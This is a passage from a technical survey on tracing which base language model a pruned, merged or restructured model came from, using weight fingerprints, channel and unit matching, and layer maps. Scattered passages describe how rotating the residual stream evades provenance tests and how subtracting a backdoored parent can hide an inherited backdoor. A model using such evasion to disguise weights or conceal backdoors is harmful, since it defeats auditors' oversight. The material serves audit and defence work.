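- Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, record the Frobenius norm of each type of matrix in every layer. This gives a curve over the depth of the model, which they stretch to a common length and correlate with the curve of another model. They tested this on more than 110 pairs.
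- Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, measure how quickly the largest singular values fall off, and assign a model to the known base with the most similar pattern. Multiplying a matrix by a constant doesn't affect this measure. Their collection has up to 499 models.
- He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, measure how evenly the singular values of each gate matrix are spread, then average the results over eight stretches of the model's depth. A version of Mistral 7B with 26 of its 32 layers scored 0.92 against the original, while no unrelated pair scored above 0.23. Each model is reduced to just eight numbers, though.

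Spectra are convenient for restructured models because they don't require matching parts, but a similar spectrum doesn't prove that two models share any weights. Chen and colleagues find that Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B have nearly the same spectral pattern, although they differ in size and neither is a fine-tune of the other. They treat this similarity as a useful sign that two models belong to the same series. It can mislead an auditor, though, because subtracting one model's weights from the other's would still be meaningless.

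### Tests that run the model

Other tests compare two models' internal activations on the same text. REEF, for example, records activations at one layer for 200 questions. For each model, it measures how similar the activations are for each pair of questions, then compares the two sets of similarities using centred kernel alignment (CKA). It compares similarities rather than the activations themselves because the two models' channels may not correspond. CKA also works when the models have different widths.

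*ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares attention patterns instead. It uses 60 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". For each pair, it subtracts one prompt's attention pattern from the other's in every head and keeps the three largest singular values of the difference. It then uses CKA to compare these values between models. Processing a 7-billion-parameter model takes about five minutes on one graphics card.

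Tang and colleagues propose a third approach, which measures how much each layer changes the residual stream relative to the stream's length, how that change differs from the previous layer's, and how far the stream has moved in total. These measures use only lengths, so the order of the channels doesn't affect them.

They compared these tests on 14 source models and their relatives, counting a score of 0.5 or more as a match:

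| Test | Runs the model? | Average, related pairs | Average, unrelated pairs | Unrelated pairs correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | No | 0.906 | 0.034 | 100% |
| ICS (HuRef) | No | 0.933 | 0.003 | 100% |
| REEF | Yes | 0.889 | 0.728 | 0% |
| AttnDiff | Yes | 0.988 | 0.751 | 28.6% |
| Layer updates (Tang and colleagues) | Yes | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% |

REEF's failure is partly statistical. With 200 samples and 8,192 channels, CKA gives two sets of random numbers a similarity of 0.976. A corrected formula lowers this to 0.001, but it still gives unrelated language models scores between 0.61 and 0.80. This is probably because models trained on similar text come to represent it in similar ways.

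The result for AttnDiff is less clear. The AttnDiff paper reports scores below 0.23 for several unrelated models, well below the 0.751 here, and a threshold above 0.5 would suit the method better. In the paper's test of 36 related and 33 unrelated models, a threshold of 0.9 produced no false matches but missed eight related models. A threshold of 0.25 missed none but wrongly accepted eight unrelated models.

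### Exact p-values for models with the same architecture

With a similarity score, the auditor has to decide how high is high enough. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) instead compute a p-value, the probability of a match at least as good as the one observed if the two models had started from separate random weights.

They can do this exactly because the order of hidden units is arbitrary. In a new model with random weights, every order is equally likely, and ordinary training treats all the units alike. So if two models are unrelated, unit 5 of one is no more likely to resemble unit 5 of the other than unit 900.

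The test takes the up matrix of the same layer in both models and computes the cosine similarity between every row of one and every row of the other. It then finds the one-to-one pairing of rows with the highest total similarity. In related models, most rows pair with the row in the same position. In unrelated models, the pairing is a random shuffle, so the layer's p-value is the probability that a random shuffle would come at least this close to the original order, which can be calculated exactly. The test then combines the p-values of all the layers into one.

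Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture, and it found all 69 related pairs. One of these was Llama 2 and Llemma, which by their count was trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, more than a third of what Llama 2 received. The p-value for this pair was below about 10⁻³⁰⁸, the limit of the computer's standard number format. To check for false alarms, they trained two models on the same data from different random weights, and the test found no relation between them.

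Comparing outputs would have been much less reliable. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but by the measure used, its answers differed more from Llama 2's than the answers of two unrelated models did.

They also tested miqu-1-70b, a leaked Mistral model, and confirmed that it is related to Llama 2 70B. Hobbyists have used miqu in many frankenmerges, so Llama 2 70B is a sensible reference for those too.

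The exact test requires both models to have the same architecture, and anyone can defeat it by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues developed a second version that runs both models on the same text. It pairs one model's hidden units with the other's twice, once by their gate values and once by their up values, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling moves a unit's gate and up rows together, so it doesn't affect the agreement. This version works for models of different widths and depths, and it linked the small Llama 3.2 models to Llama 3.1 8B and showed which of the 8B model's layers theirs came from. It doesn't give exact p-values, although its results for 141 pairs of unrelated models were distributed as valid p-values would be.

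### Results on restructured models

LeaFBench is a common benchmark for provenance tests. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), it contains 149 models derived from seven base models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. Zhang and Goldstein report an accuracy of 0.892 for REEF, 0.992 for HuRef and 1.000 for their own method, MDIR. MDIR uses the embedding tables of two models to match their channels and to calculate how likely such a match would be by chance.

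We can learn little about restructured models from these figures because, as Zhang and Goldstein point out, LeaFBench has no pruned or up-scaled ones. Some of its 149 entries differ from their base only in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. Their weights are unchanged, so any test based on weights should match them to their base.

Two studies ran several of these tests on the Sheared LLaMA models. These are the similarities to the original Llama 2 7B that each reported:

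| Test | Study | 1.3B, just pruned | 1.3B, after recovery training | 2.7B, just pruned | 2.7B, after recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Tang and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| PCS | *ATTNDIFF* | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ICS | Tang and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ICS | *ATTNDIFF* | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| REEF | Tang and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
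| REEF | *ATTNDIFF* | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| AttnDiff | Tang and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| AttnDiff | *ATTNDIFF* | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Layer updates | Tang and colleagues | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

PCS fails completely, with scores no higher than the average for unrelated models. This is to be expected when the surviving rows and columns have moved but are still compared by position. ICS fails partly because of where the threshold is set. Most of its scores are below 0.5, but unrelated pairs average 0.003, so a score of 0.3 is still evidence of a relation. With REEF, by contrast, all four pruned models in the tests by Tang and colleagues resembled Llama 2 less than the average unrelated model did.

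The two studies also report different scores for some of the same models. For Llemma, Tang and colleagues report an ICS of 0.02, while Zhang and colleagues report 0.51 in *ATTNDIFF*. Details such as the choice of tokens evidently affect the score, so an auditor should run any of these tests on a few models of known origin before trusting a threshold.

MDIR works better on restructured models, at least when the embeddings survive. For Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen1.5-1.8B, Zhang and Goldstein report a p-value of 10 to the power of −361,049, which leaves no real doubt about which dense model the mixture-of-experts model came from. The method also links Qwen2-57B-A14B to Qwen2-7B, which agrees with Qwen's own report. For the pruned Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, the p-value is about 10 to the power of −6,918.

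Replacing the embeddings weakens the test only temporarily. Zhang and Goldstein gave Qwen2.5-0.5B a new vocabulary and an embedding table that started at zero. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, MDIR detected no significant relation to the original model. By 3.3 billion tokens, it detected one, because the rest of the model had pushed the new embeddings into the old arrangement of channels.

### Finding the parent among several relatives

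A positive result means that two models share an origin, but not necessarily that one descends from the other. They could be fine-tunes of the same base, or they could have been trained on different data from the same random starting weights, which MDIR also counts as related. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that their method can't determine which of two relatives is closer to a third. A smaller p-value doesn't reliably indicate a closer relationship, because it also depends on how many channels the models have.

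Similarity is symmetric, so comparing two models can't reveal which came first. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, solve this by adding a third model from the same family. Suppose a parent has two children, fine-tuned separately. Seen from the parent, the two changes point in nearly unrelated directions. Seen from one child, the way to the parent and the way to the other child both begin by undoing that child's own fine-tuning, so they point in similar directions. If ρ is the cosine similarity between the children's changes and λ is the size of the first child's change divided by that of the second, the similarity is

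ρ from the parent, and (λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ) from the first child.

If the changes are equally large and unrelated, the value is 0 when measured from the parent and 0.71 when measured from the child, so the model with the lower value is probably the parent. This rule fails if ρ is greater than λ/2, for instance when the first child was trained much less than the second and changed in a similar direction.

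On 176 models from 16 families, the rule picked the right parent in 95.3% of cases. Telling parent-child pairs from sibling pairs was harder, with 82.4% balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for the two kinds of pair). Li and colleagues took the correct answers from Hugging Face's own records, so any errors in those records were treated as correct. The method subtracts one model's weights from another's, so an auditor would first have to restructure the other models in the same way as the derivative.

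Why not simply choose the candidate with the smallest diff? This works for lightly trained models. Suppose that A and B are fine-tunes of a base model W, each 1% away from it, and that someone made the derivative D by training A further. If all the changes point in unrelated directions, the diffs have these sizes:

| Reference | What the diff contains | Further training of 1% | Further training of 10% |
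|---|---|---|---|
| A, the true parent | The further training | 1.00% | 10.00% |
| W, the base model | The further training and A's fine-tuning | 1.41% | 10.05% |
| B, the sibling | All of the above, minus B's fine-tuning | 1.73% | 10.10% |

After heavy training, such as the recovery training of a pruned model, the three are almost equal. A better method is to look for A's fine-tuning in the diff against W. With a = A − W, the auditor computes

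c = ⟨D − W, a⟩ / ‖a‖²

which should be close to 1 if D came from A, and close to 0 if it came straight from W. But this too can mislead. If the further training is ten times as large as a and has a cosine similarity with it of only 0.1, it adds 1 to c, and a model made directly from W looks like a descendant of A.

Merging makes the parents even harder to tell apart. In *ATTNDIFF*, a model made by merging three fine-tunes had a PCS of at least 0.998 with each of them. All three are versions of Mistral 7B, so other light fine-tunes of Mistral would probably score about as high.

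Ogawa and colleagues reconstruct whole family trees without access to the weights. They run each model on examples of the tasks that developers might have used for fine-tuning and measure the probability it assigns to the correct answers. A child usually inherits its parent's improvement on a task and adds one of its own. On 25 small trees, their method found the right parent for 74% of the models when given the actual training examples, compared with 13 to 17% for guessing. It requires the complete set of models and a list of the possible tasks, and it doesn't cover merged models.

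### Choosing a reference that could itself be harmful

None of these tests can show whether a derivative is safe. A good provenance test is unaffected by fine-tuning, so it won't detect a backdoor added that way. In one comparison, the layer-update test by Tang and colleagues scored all six fine-tunes of Llama 2 above 0.999, and a backdoored one could well score the same.

Subtracting the true parent can hide a problem. If A already had a backdoor and D inherited it, the backdoor cancels in D − A but remains in D − W. The nearest ancestor gives the clearest view of the most recent training, but an auditor who has no reason to trust it should also compare D with an earlier ancestor that they do trust, after applying the same restructuring to that ancestor.

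## How can channels, heads and hidden units be put back in correspondence?

An auditor who knows the base model still has to find the counterpart of each channel, head and hidden unit. Pruning drops some of these parts, Qwen's developers shuffled hidden units before splitting them into experts, and someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder nearly everything. But the possible changes are limited because the rearranged model has to keep working.

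### Changes that cancel out

A symmetry of a network is a change to its weights that leaves its output the same for every input. Reordering the hidden units of a block is the simplest example. One block of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden units, which can be arranged in about 10^53,363 orders, and the block computes the same function in all of them.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes another symmetry of gated blocks. Multiplying a unit's row in the up matrix by c and dividing its column in the down matrix by c leaves the block's output unchanged. The gate row can't be rescaled this way because its value passes through a nonlinear function. With c = 2, the diff of the up row is as large as the original row, even though the model computes the same function. A negative c also works, but it makes the up row and its counterpart point in opposite directions. Matching units by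 their gate rows avoids both problems.

Attention heads can also change places, but grouped-query attention restricts this. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads in eight groups of four. A whole group can move with its shared key and value heads, and query heads can trade places within their group, but a query head that moved to another group would be compared with the wrong keys. That leaves 8! · (4!)⁸ possible orders (about 4 × 10¹⁵) instead of 32! (about 3 × 10³⁵).

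The weights inside each head can also change without affecting its output. According to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), one can multiply a head's query matrix by any invertible matrix, as long as a matching change to the key matrix cancels the effect. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which most open models use, rules out nearly all of these changes. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. Each pair rotates at a different rate, so mixing or swapping coordinates from different pairs would change the attention scores. According to *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), only one rotation and one scaling per pair remain. For a head with 128 coordinates, that leaves 128 free numbers instead of 16,384, and with grouped attention each group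 has only one such set.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) gives a theorem about what two attention blocks must have in common if they compute the same function. In effect, it shows that heads are linearly independent, so a combination of other heads can't normally replace one. An auditor can therefore look for whole heads rather than for one head's work spread over several others.

A model's channels can also be reordered without meaningfully changing its output. In *SELF*, Zhang and colleagues reordered every channel of a model, which changed its query and key matrices substantially but its output scores by only about 0.00008. Rotating the residual stream, as SliceGPT does before cutting it, hides a model's origin more effectively. Zhu and colleagues rotated Llama 2 7B and replaced its normalisation scales, adjusting the other weights to compensate. HuRef's three matrix products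 are unaffected by reordering, but after these changes their similarity to the original's was only 0.08 to 0.10, almost as low as for unrelated models.

| Part | Changes that cancel out |
|---|---|
| Hidden units | Any order, and scaling a unit's up row against its down column |
| Heads | Any order of the groups, and of the query heads within a group |
| Coordinates of a head in Q and K, with RoPE | Rotating and scaling each pair |
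| Coordinates of a head in V and O | Any invertible matrix |
| Channels | Any order, and any rotation if the readers absorb the normalisation scales |

Ordinary training does little to rotate the stream. Rotation doesn't change the model's error, so the gradient has no component in that direction, and plain gradient descent doesn't move the weights that way. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that this argument is not exact for AdamW, a common optimiser that adjusts each weight's step size separately. Still, their method gave very strong results even on models with trillions of tokens of further training. They also report that no model in LeaFBench has rearranged components inside its attention blocks. For an ordinary derivative, the auditor therefore mostly has to find out which parts of the base model were kept.

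### Matching channels through the embeddings

The auditor has to match the channels first, because a hidden unit's row in the gate matrix is a list of weights for particular channels. The embedding table is a good place to start. Each of its rows belongs to a known token, so the row for "take" in one model corresponds to the row for "take" in the other, whatever order the channels are in. Zhang and Goldstein use this in MDIR, which has four steps:

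1. Take the tokens that both vocabularies contain and put their embeddings in two tables, E for the base model and E′ for the derivative, with one row per token and one column per channel.
2. Compute the product E′ᵀE. Its entry in row i and column j compares the derivative's channel i with the base model's channel j across all the shared tokens.
3. Extract the product's orthogonal factor Ũ, which is the rotation or reflection that best turns one table into the other.
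4. Find the permutation P closest to Ũ. This pairs each channel of the derivative with one channel of the base model.

Step 3 is necessary because a model's channels overlap with each other. Take three tokens and two channels, with E = [2 0; 1 1; 0 1]. If the derivative has the same embeddings with the channels swapped, then E′ = [0 2; 1 1; 1 0] and

E′ᵀE = [1 2; 5 1]

The larger entries, 2 and 5, suggest a swap, but the two 1s confuse the picture. They come from the token for which both channels are active. Polar decomposition removes them by splitting the matrix into an orthogonal factor, which only turns or reflects, and a symmetric factor, which only stretches:

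[1 2; 5 1] = [0 1; 1 0] · [5 1; 1 2]

The orthogonal factor is exactly the swap. Setting every singular value σ to 1 in the singular value decomposition gives the same factor. The answer is unique only if the vocabularies share at least as many tokens as there are channels, which is rarely a problem.

In real models, training has changed the embeddings, so Ũ is only roughly a permutation matrix. Step 4 therefore chooses one entry in each row and column so that the chosen entries have the largest possible sum. This is an assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves in time cubic in the number of channels. It is quicker to take the largest entry in each row and check that no column is chosen twice.

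If no permutation fits well, someone may have rotated the stream. Zhang and Goldstein then use Ũ itself, their best estimate of the rotation, to compare the layers. But a fitted rotation can make unrelated matrices look more alike, because a rotation of 4,096 channels has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers. When Zhu and colleagues tried to undo rotations by a least-squares fit of one model's weights to the other's, the fit also aligned models trained independently. It is safer to fit the rotation on some of the weights, such as the embeddings, and test it on others.

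### The p-value, and a model with a new vocabulary

The sum of the chosen entries is the trace c = Tr(PŨᵀ). If the match is perfect, c equals the number of channels, n. If the models are unrelated, Ũ should be a random orthogonal matrix. For a permutation fixed in advance, c then behaves like a draw from the standard normal distribution, almost always between −3 and 3, and the chance of reaching a high value c is roughly exp(−c²/2). But MDIR picks the best of all n! permutations, so Zhang and Goldstein multiply by that number:

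p ≤ n! · exp(−c²/2)

They derive the exponential part for large n and leave out a constant factor, so the bound is approximate.

Their retraining of Qwen2.5-0.5B with a new vocabulary shows how the two factors compete. The model has 896 channels, and training continued for 12 billion tokens:

| Training tokens (billions) | Trace c (maximum 896) | p-value | Channels matched correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
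| 1.64 | 94.5 | Not significant | 110 |
| 3.28 | 179.6 | 10^−4,750 | 828 |
| 4.82 | 254.6 | 10^−11,813 | 896 |
| 12.05 | 325.9 | 10^−20,806 | 896 |

For n = 896, the factor n! is about 10^2,258. At the end of training, c = 325.9 gives

exp(−325.9²/2) = exp(−53,105) ≈ 10^−23,063

and multiplying the two gives about 10^−20,805. (The published exponent differs by one, presumably because c is rounded here.) At the first checkpoint, c = 94.5 gives exp(−4,465), or about 10^−1,939. Multiplying by 10^2,258 gives a "bound" of 10^319, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. For 896 channels, the trace has to pass about 102 before the bound drops below 1.

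A trace of 94.5 is about what chance would produce. The entries of a random orthogonal matrix of this size are typically around 0.033, and the largest in a row is a little over three times that. The largest entries of all the rows add up to about 96, slightly more than a one-to-one pairing can reach.

Yet the first checkpoint contains strong evidence of a different kind. MDIR matched 110 channels to the right position, whereas a random pairing gets one right on average. The probability of 110 correct matches by chance is below 1 in 10^178. This calculation helps only if the auditor suspects in advance that the channels kept their order, which they usually do in an ordinary derivative.

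By 4.82 billion tokens every channel was matched correctly, even though the trace was only 28% of the maximum. The right pairing only has to fit better than the alternatives. A correct match gives the auditor the channel order for all the other matrices, but it doesn't give the new embeddings a reference, because they started at zero.

### Adding noise to the embeddings

Zhang and Goldstein also tested whether random noise could hide the match. They added noise to the embedding tables of two models and compared each noisy table with the original. A noise level of 1 means that the noise is as large as the weights themselves. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B:

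| Noise level | Trace, as a share of the maximum | Cosine similarity | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.000 | 54.1% |
| 0.3 | 99.9% | 0.958 | 51.3% |
| 1 | 99.2% | 0.707 | 26.0% |
| 3 | 93.1% | 0.316 | 24.9% |

At level 1 the model does little better than guessing on MMLU, but the channels still match almost perfectly. Qwen3-0.6B-Base gave a similar result, with a trace of 1,022 out of 1,024.

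The match survives the noise because E′ᵀE sums contributions from more than 100,000 tokens. The signal shared by the two tables grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while independent noise grows only with the square root of that number. The test covers only random noise in the embeddings. Someone trying to hide a model's origin would do better to rotate the stream, which doesn't reduce the model's quality.

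### Matching hidden units

Once the channels are in the same order, the auditor can compare hidden units directly. MATCH, the pairing step in the exact test by Zhu and colleagues, compares them by cosine similarity and pairs them by solving another assignment problem.

Matching each unit to its most similar base unit can produce a poor overall pairing. Suppose unit A has a similarity of 0.9 with base unit 1 and 0.8 with base unit 2, while unit B has 0.85 with base unit 1 and 0.1 with base unit 2. Pairing A with base unit 1 leaves B with base unit 2, for a total similarity of 1.0. The assignment algorithm pairs A with base unit 2 and B with base unit 1, for a total of 1.65.

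Such near-ties should be rare between a base model and its derivative. Two random rows of 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, and the best of 14,336 random candidates reaches only about 0.06. Real weights are not fully random, but a true counterpart would still stand out if heavy training had reduced its similarity to 0.3. The auditor can check the result by matching the gate, up and down matrices separately, since all three should give the same pairing. Zhang and Goldstein use the same three matrices in MDIR but suggest that one is enough if there is little noise, because their method needs a lot of computation for so many units.

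MATCH also works on activations, as in the second version of Zhu and colleagues' test. They used this version to compare Llama 3.2 3B with Llama 3.1 8B, matching the units of the first block by their up values. The weight rows can't be compared directly because the smaller model's are too short, with 3,072 channels against 4,096 in the larger model. The smaller model's 8,192 units matched units spread across all 14,336 in the larger one.

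This rules out Meta having simply kept the first 8,192 units. If the selection is spread evenly across the base matrix, about 3,500 of the surviving units came from after the first 8,192. A script that crops the base matrix to fit would leave out the base units they came from and mispair most of the rest.

But matching activations can also succeed when none of a block's original weights remain. Zhu and colleagues took Vicuna 7B, a fine-tune of Llama 2 7B, and replaced one feed-forward block at a time with a new block twice as wide. They trained each new block, starting from random weights, to imitate the old block's output on random inputs. Their test still linked all 32 retrained blocks to Llama 2, with a statistic of 10^−479 for the first. The new units had apparently learned the same functions as the old ones. Such a match helps trace a model's origin, but a diff between the new and old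 weights would not show what fine-tuning changed, because the new weights didn't start from the old ones. Before subtracting, an auditor should check that the matched units have similar weights as well as similar activations.

### Weight matching in Git Re-Basin

Work on merging popularized matching whole networks by their weights. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) wanted to average two networks trained from different random weights. The averaged network normally performs badly, partly because the two networks' hidden units are in different orders. They therefore looked for the reordering of one network's hidden units that brings its weights as close as possible to the other's.

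In a plain network, where each layer feeds directly into the next, reordering a layer's units moves the rows of one matrix and the columns of the following one. Most matrices therefore depend on two unknown orders. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best combination of orders is NP-hard when there are more than two layers, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. They instead hold all the orders fixed except one, which leaves an ordinary assignment problem that they solve exactly. They then move to another layer and repeat until nothing changes. This takes from seconds to a few minutes, but the result may not be the best possible.

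Ainsworth and colleagues also tried matching activations, which handles each layer separately but requires running both networks on data. In their experiments, this worked about as well as matching weights, but weight matching was far faster. The recent overview *Model Merging* (2026) describes the same choice between the two methods.

An auditor's problem is easier than theirs. In a transformer, a hidden unit appears in only three matrices, all in the same layer. If the embeddings have already settled the order of the channels, each block becomes a separate assignment problem. With G, U and D for the gate, up and down matrices, and primes for the derivative, the table of similarities is

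S = G′Gᵀ + U′Uᵀ + D′ᵀD

The entry in row i and column j compares unit i of the derivative with unit j of the base across all three matrices. A single run of the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without iterating between layers.

### Extending weight matching to transformers

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) extended the method to attention heads and rotated streams. It compares heads by two products, W_QᵀW_K and W_O·W_V, because changes inside a head that leave its output the same cancel in both. The difference between two heads is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding products, and solving an assignment problem finds the pairing with the smallest total difference. In a model with grouped attention, the auditor would have to pair whole groups first and then the query heads within them.

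Pairing heads as complete units, without mixing their contents, also helps when moving a diff between models. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) takes the diff between a fine-tuned model and its old base, reorders it to fit a newer base, and adds it to the newer base's weights. Pairing heads this way gave better results on the fine-tuned task than the alternatives, which included leaving the heads in their original order.

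For the residual stream, Theus and colleagues fit one rotation for the whole model, using essentially the same calculation as MDIR's third step but applied to the weights along the stream. They tested the alignment by measuring the loss barrier, which is the extra prediction error at the worst point on the straight line between two models' weights. Between two small six-layer GPT-2-style models trained from scratch, the barrier was 4.35 without alignment and 1.57 with weight matching. When they refined the alignment by training it to reduce the averaged model's error, the barrier fell to 0.41. This refinement hardly changed the pairing of heads and hidden units, and most of the improvement came from a better rotation.

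These models had no common ancestor, so a successful alignment is not evidence that one model came from another. A low barrier also doesn't mean that the weights have become nearly equal. An auditor needs a separate provenance test, or a comparison with how well unrelated models of the same size align. Theus and colleagues note that they tested only small language models, and their results are only suggestive for models with billions of parameters.

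### When the two models differ in size

If pruning removed channels, E′ᵀE is no longer square. For Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, it has 2,048 rows and 4,096 columns. The assignment then matches each channel of the smaller model to one channel of the larger model and leaves half of the larger model's channels unmatched. When Zhang and Goldstein plotted the orthogonal factor for this pair, the strong entries formed an uneven slanting line instead of a diagonal. The surviving channels had stayed roughly in order, and about every second channel of the larger model was missing.

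The auditor matches hidden units the same way, first cutting the base model's rows down to the surviving channels and then matching the shorter rows. For the first block of Llama 3.2 3B, this gives a table with 8,192 rows and 14,336 columns and leaves 6,144 base units without a partner. Zhu and colleagues instead pad the smaller side with zeros so that both sides have the same number of units.

A strict one-to-one pairing is wrong for some kinds of restructuring. In a mixture of experts, several experts may contain copies of the same base unit, so the auditor has to match each expert with the base block separately. A merged key head has to be matched with several base heads. If it is the average of four unrelated heads of equal norm, it has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each of the four and about 0 with the rest, so the auditor should look for a group of similar scores instead of one high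 score.

Theus and colleagues point out that a head can also be split into two heads with the same attention pattern, where one writes, say, 30% of the original output and the other 70%, so their sum is unchanged. The two heads share their query–key product, which would reveal the split.

Theus and colleagues show that a model with a narrow stream can be rewritten as one with a wider stream and exactly the same function, using a rectangular matrix in place of a square rotation. An auditor could use this to express a sliced model in the base model's channels. Fitting the base model into the narrower stream, however, loses whatever lies outside that stream.

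### Where the V and O matrices stay undetermined

RoPE acts on queries and keys but not on values. For each value head, anyone can therefore choose an invertible matrix H and store

W_V′ = H · W_V and W_O′ = W_O · H⁻¹

without changing the model, because H⁻¹ and H cancel in the product W_O′·W_V′. With grouped attention, all the query heads in a group have to use the same H.

A developer may have an innocent reason to rotate a model's weights. *GaugeQuant* (2026) describes a method that learns rotations of the value and output matrices to reduce the accuracy lost when they are stored with fewer bits. The method does not rotate the query and key matrices because RoPE allows too few rotations there to help.

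MDIR looks for an orthogonal matrix relating the two versions of W_V. If the true matrix, H, also stretches some directions more than others, Zhang and Goldstein can't guarantee their method recovers it, and they leave the general case open. An auditor could instead fit H by ordinary least squares. With 128 coordinates and 4,096 channels, W_V gives 524,288 equations for the 16,384 unknown entries of H, and the fit is exact if nobody has trained the model since.

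Further training makes the answer ambiguous, as a head with a single coordinate shows. Suppose the base model has a value weight of 2 and an output weight of 3, so their product is 6. The derivative has 4 and 1.8, with a product of 7.2. Two different histories lead to these numbers:

| | After training | Rescaling | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training raised the output weight by 20% | 2 and 3.6 | V × 2, O ÷ 2 | 4 and 1.8 |
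| Training raised the value weight by 20% | 2.4 and 3 | V × 5/3, O ÷ 5/3 | 4 and 1.8 |

Both matrices are available in full, and still nothing in them reveals which one training changed. Only the product has a definite diff, which here is a rise of 20%. For a real head, the auditor can likewise compute

W_O′·W_V′ − W_O·W_V

after matching the channels and heads. The result is the same for every choice of H. Its strongest directions are still directions that the head writes into the residual stream, so the auditor can decode them as usual, but can't assign the change to V or O.

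## How can each layer be traced to the layer it came from?

A weight diff requires a map from each layer to its source, which developers of restructured models often don't publish. How hard the map is to recover depends mostly on how much training the layers received after the restructuring. If they received none, an auditor can find every source by looking for identical matrices.

### Matching untrained copies by their hashes

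A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any amount of data into a short code. The same data always gives the same code, and two different matrices practically never share one. The auditor hashes every matrix in the base model and the derivative, then matches the codes to find which base layer each derivative layer came from. This requires reading each file only once. For Goliath, the frankenmerge of two Llama 2 fine-tunes, the auditor would hash both parents and could then identify each layer's parent as well as its number in that parent. If two layers in one file have the same codes, one is a copy of the other, and the auditor can see this without knowing the base model.

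Hashes also help when training changed only part of a model. LLaMA Pro's developers froze the 32 original layers, so those layers should still match Llama 2's. LoRA often adapts only some of the matrices, and the rest keep their hashes. The auditor should ignore matrices of zeros, though, because their hashes match wherever the layers came from. In all eight of LLaMA Pro's new layers, the matrices that write to the residual stream start as zeros.

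Hashes no longer match after the number format changes. Most open models store each weight in 16 bits, either as bfloat16, which has 8 significant binary digits, or as float16, which has 11 but covers a narrower range. Converting from float16 to bfloat16 rounds each weight by up to 0.4%. Converting to 32 bits changes no values, but the hashes still change because each number takes up more bytes. Some conversion scripts also reorder the rows of Q and K to suit a different implementation of rotary position encoding. In all these cases, the auditor can apply the same conversion to the base model and hash the result. The same method works for copies at reduced strength if the recipe gives the factor.

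Further training is a harder problem, because changing one weight changes the code of the whole matrix. Counting identical entries is more reliable, because a lightly trained matrix can keep many of its entries exactly. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.0001 apart, so rounding erases most changes much smaller than that. Two unrelated matrices with weights around 0.02 should agree on well under 1% of their entries.

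### Comparing every layer with every other

Further training changes the copied weights, so the auditor has to measure how similar the layers are instead of checking whether they are equal. The results go into a table with one row for each layer of the derivative and one column for each layer of the base model. For SOLAR and Mistral 7B, that makes 48 × 32 = 1,536 comparisons. If nobody restructured the model, the high values form a diagonal. The diagonal jumps to the right where a developer deleted layers and back to the left where a repeated block begins.

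If the shapes match and the channels are in their original order, the cosine similarity between two matrices is enough to fill the table. Unrelated matrices score close to zero, so a true source should score noticeably higher even after heavy training.

Zhang and Goldstein built MDIR to work on models of different widths too. After matching the channels through the embeddings, it compares the value matrices of each pair of layers by computing

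W_V′ · P · W_Vᵀ

where P pairs the derivative's channels with the base model's. Each entry of the product compares one coordinate of the derivative's value heads with one coordinate of the base model's. MDIR then computes a trace and a p-value from this product as it did for the embeddings, with an extra factor for the number of layers.

Mistral 7B's value matrix has 1,024 rows, so the trace can be at most 1,024. The bound on the p-value drops below 1 once the trace passes about 110. At half the maximum trace, the p-value is already about 10^−54,000, which leaves little room for doubt. The value matrix is also practical because it is small. Matching 14,336 hidden units instead of 1,024 rows would take the Hungarian algorithm about 2,700 times as long for every pair of layers.

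For SOLAR, this gave two clean diagonals, one for Mistral's first 24 layers and one for its last 24, as SOLAR's developers describe. Zhang and Goldstein also found a source in Llama 3.1 8B for each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. The sources are layers 0 to 5, every third layer from 8 to 29, and the last two layers.

They made the same two tables with REEF, which compares activations. For Llama 3.2 1B, many pairs of layers had similarly high scores, so the true source didn't stand out. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B-Base, which are unrelated, some pairs of layers still scored above 0.9 with REEF, while MDIR's table showed only noise. The residual stream probably explains these high scores. Each layer adds a fairly small update to it, so the activations after layer 10 look much like those after layer 11, even though the two layers have unrelated weights.

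### Testing whether the gate and up matrices agree

Zhu and colleagues, at Stanford, fill the table by applying the second version of their test, which runs both models, to every pair of layers. They measure how well the gate pairing and the up pairing of the hidden units agree by the rank correlation

r = 1 − 6 · Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

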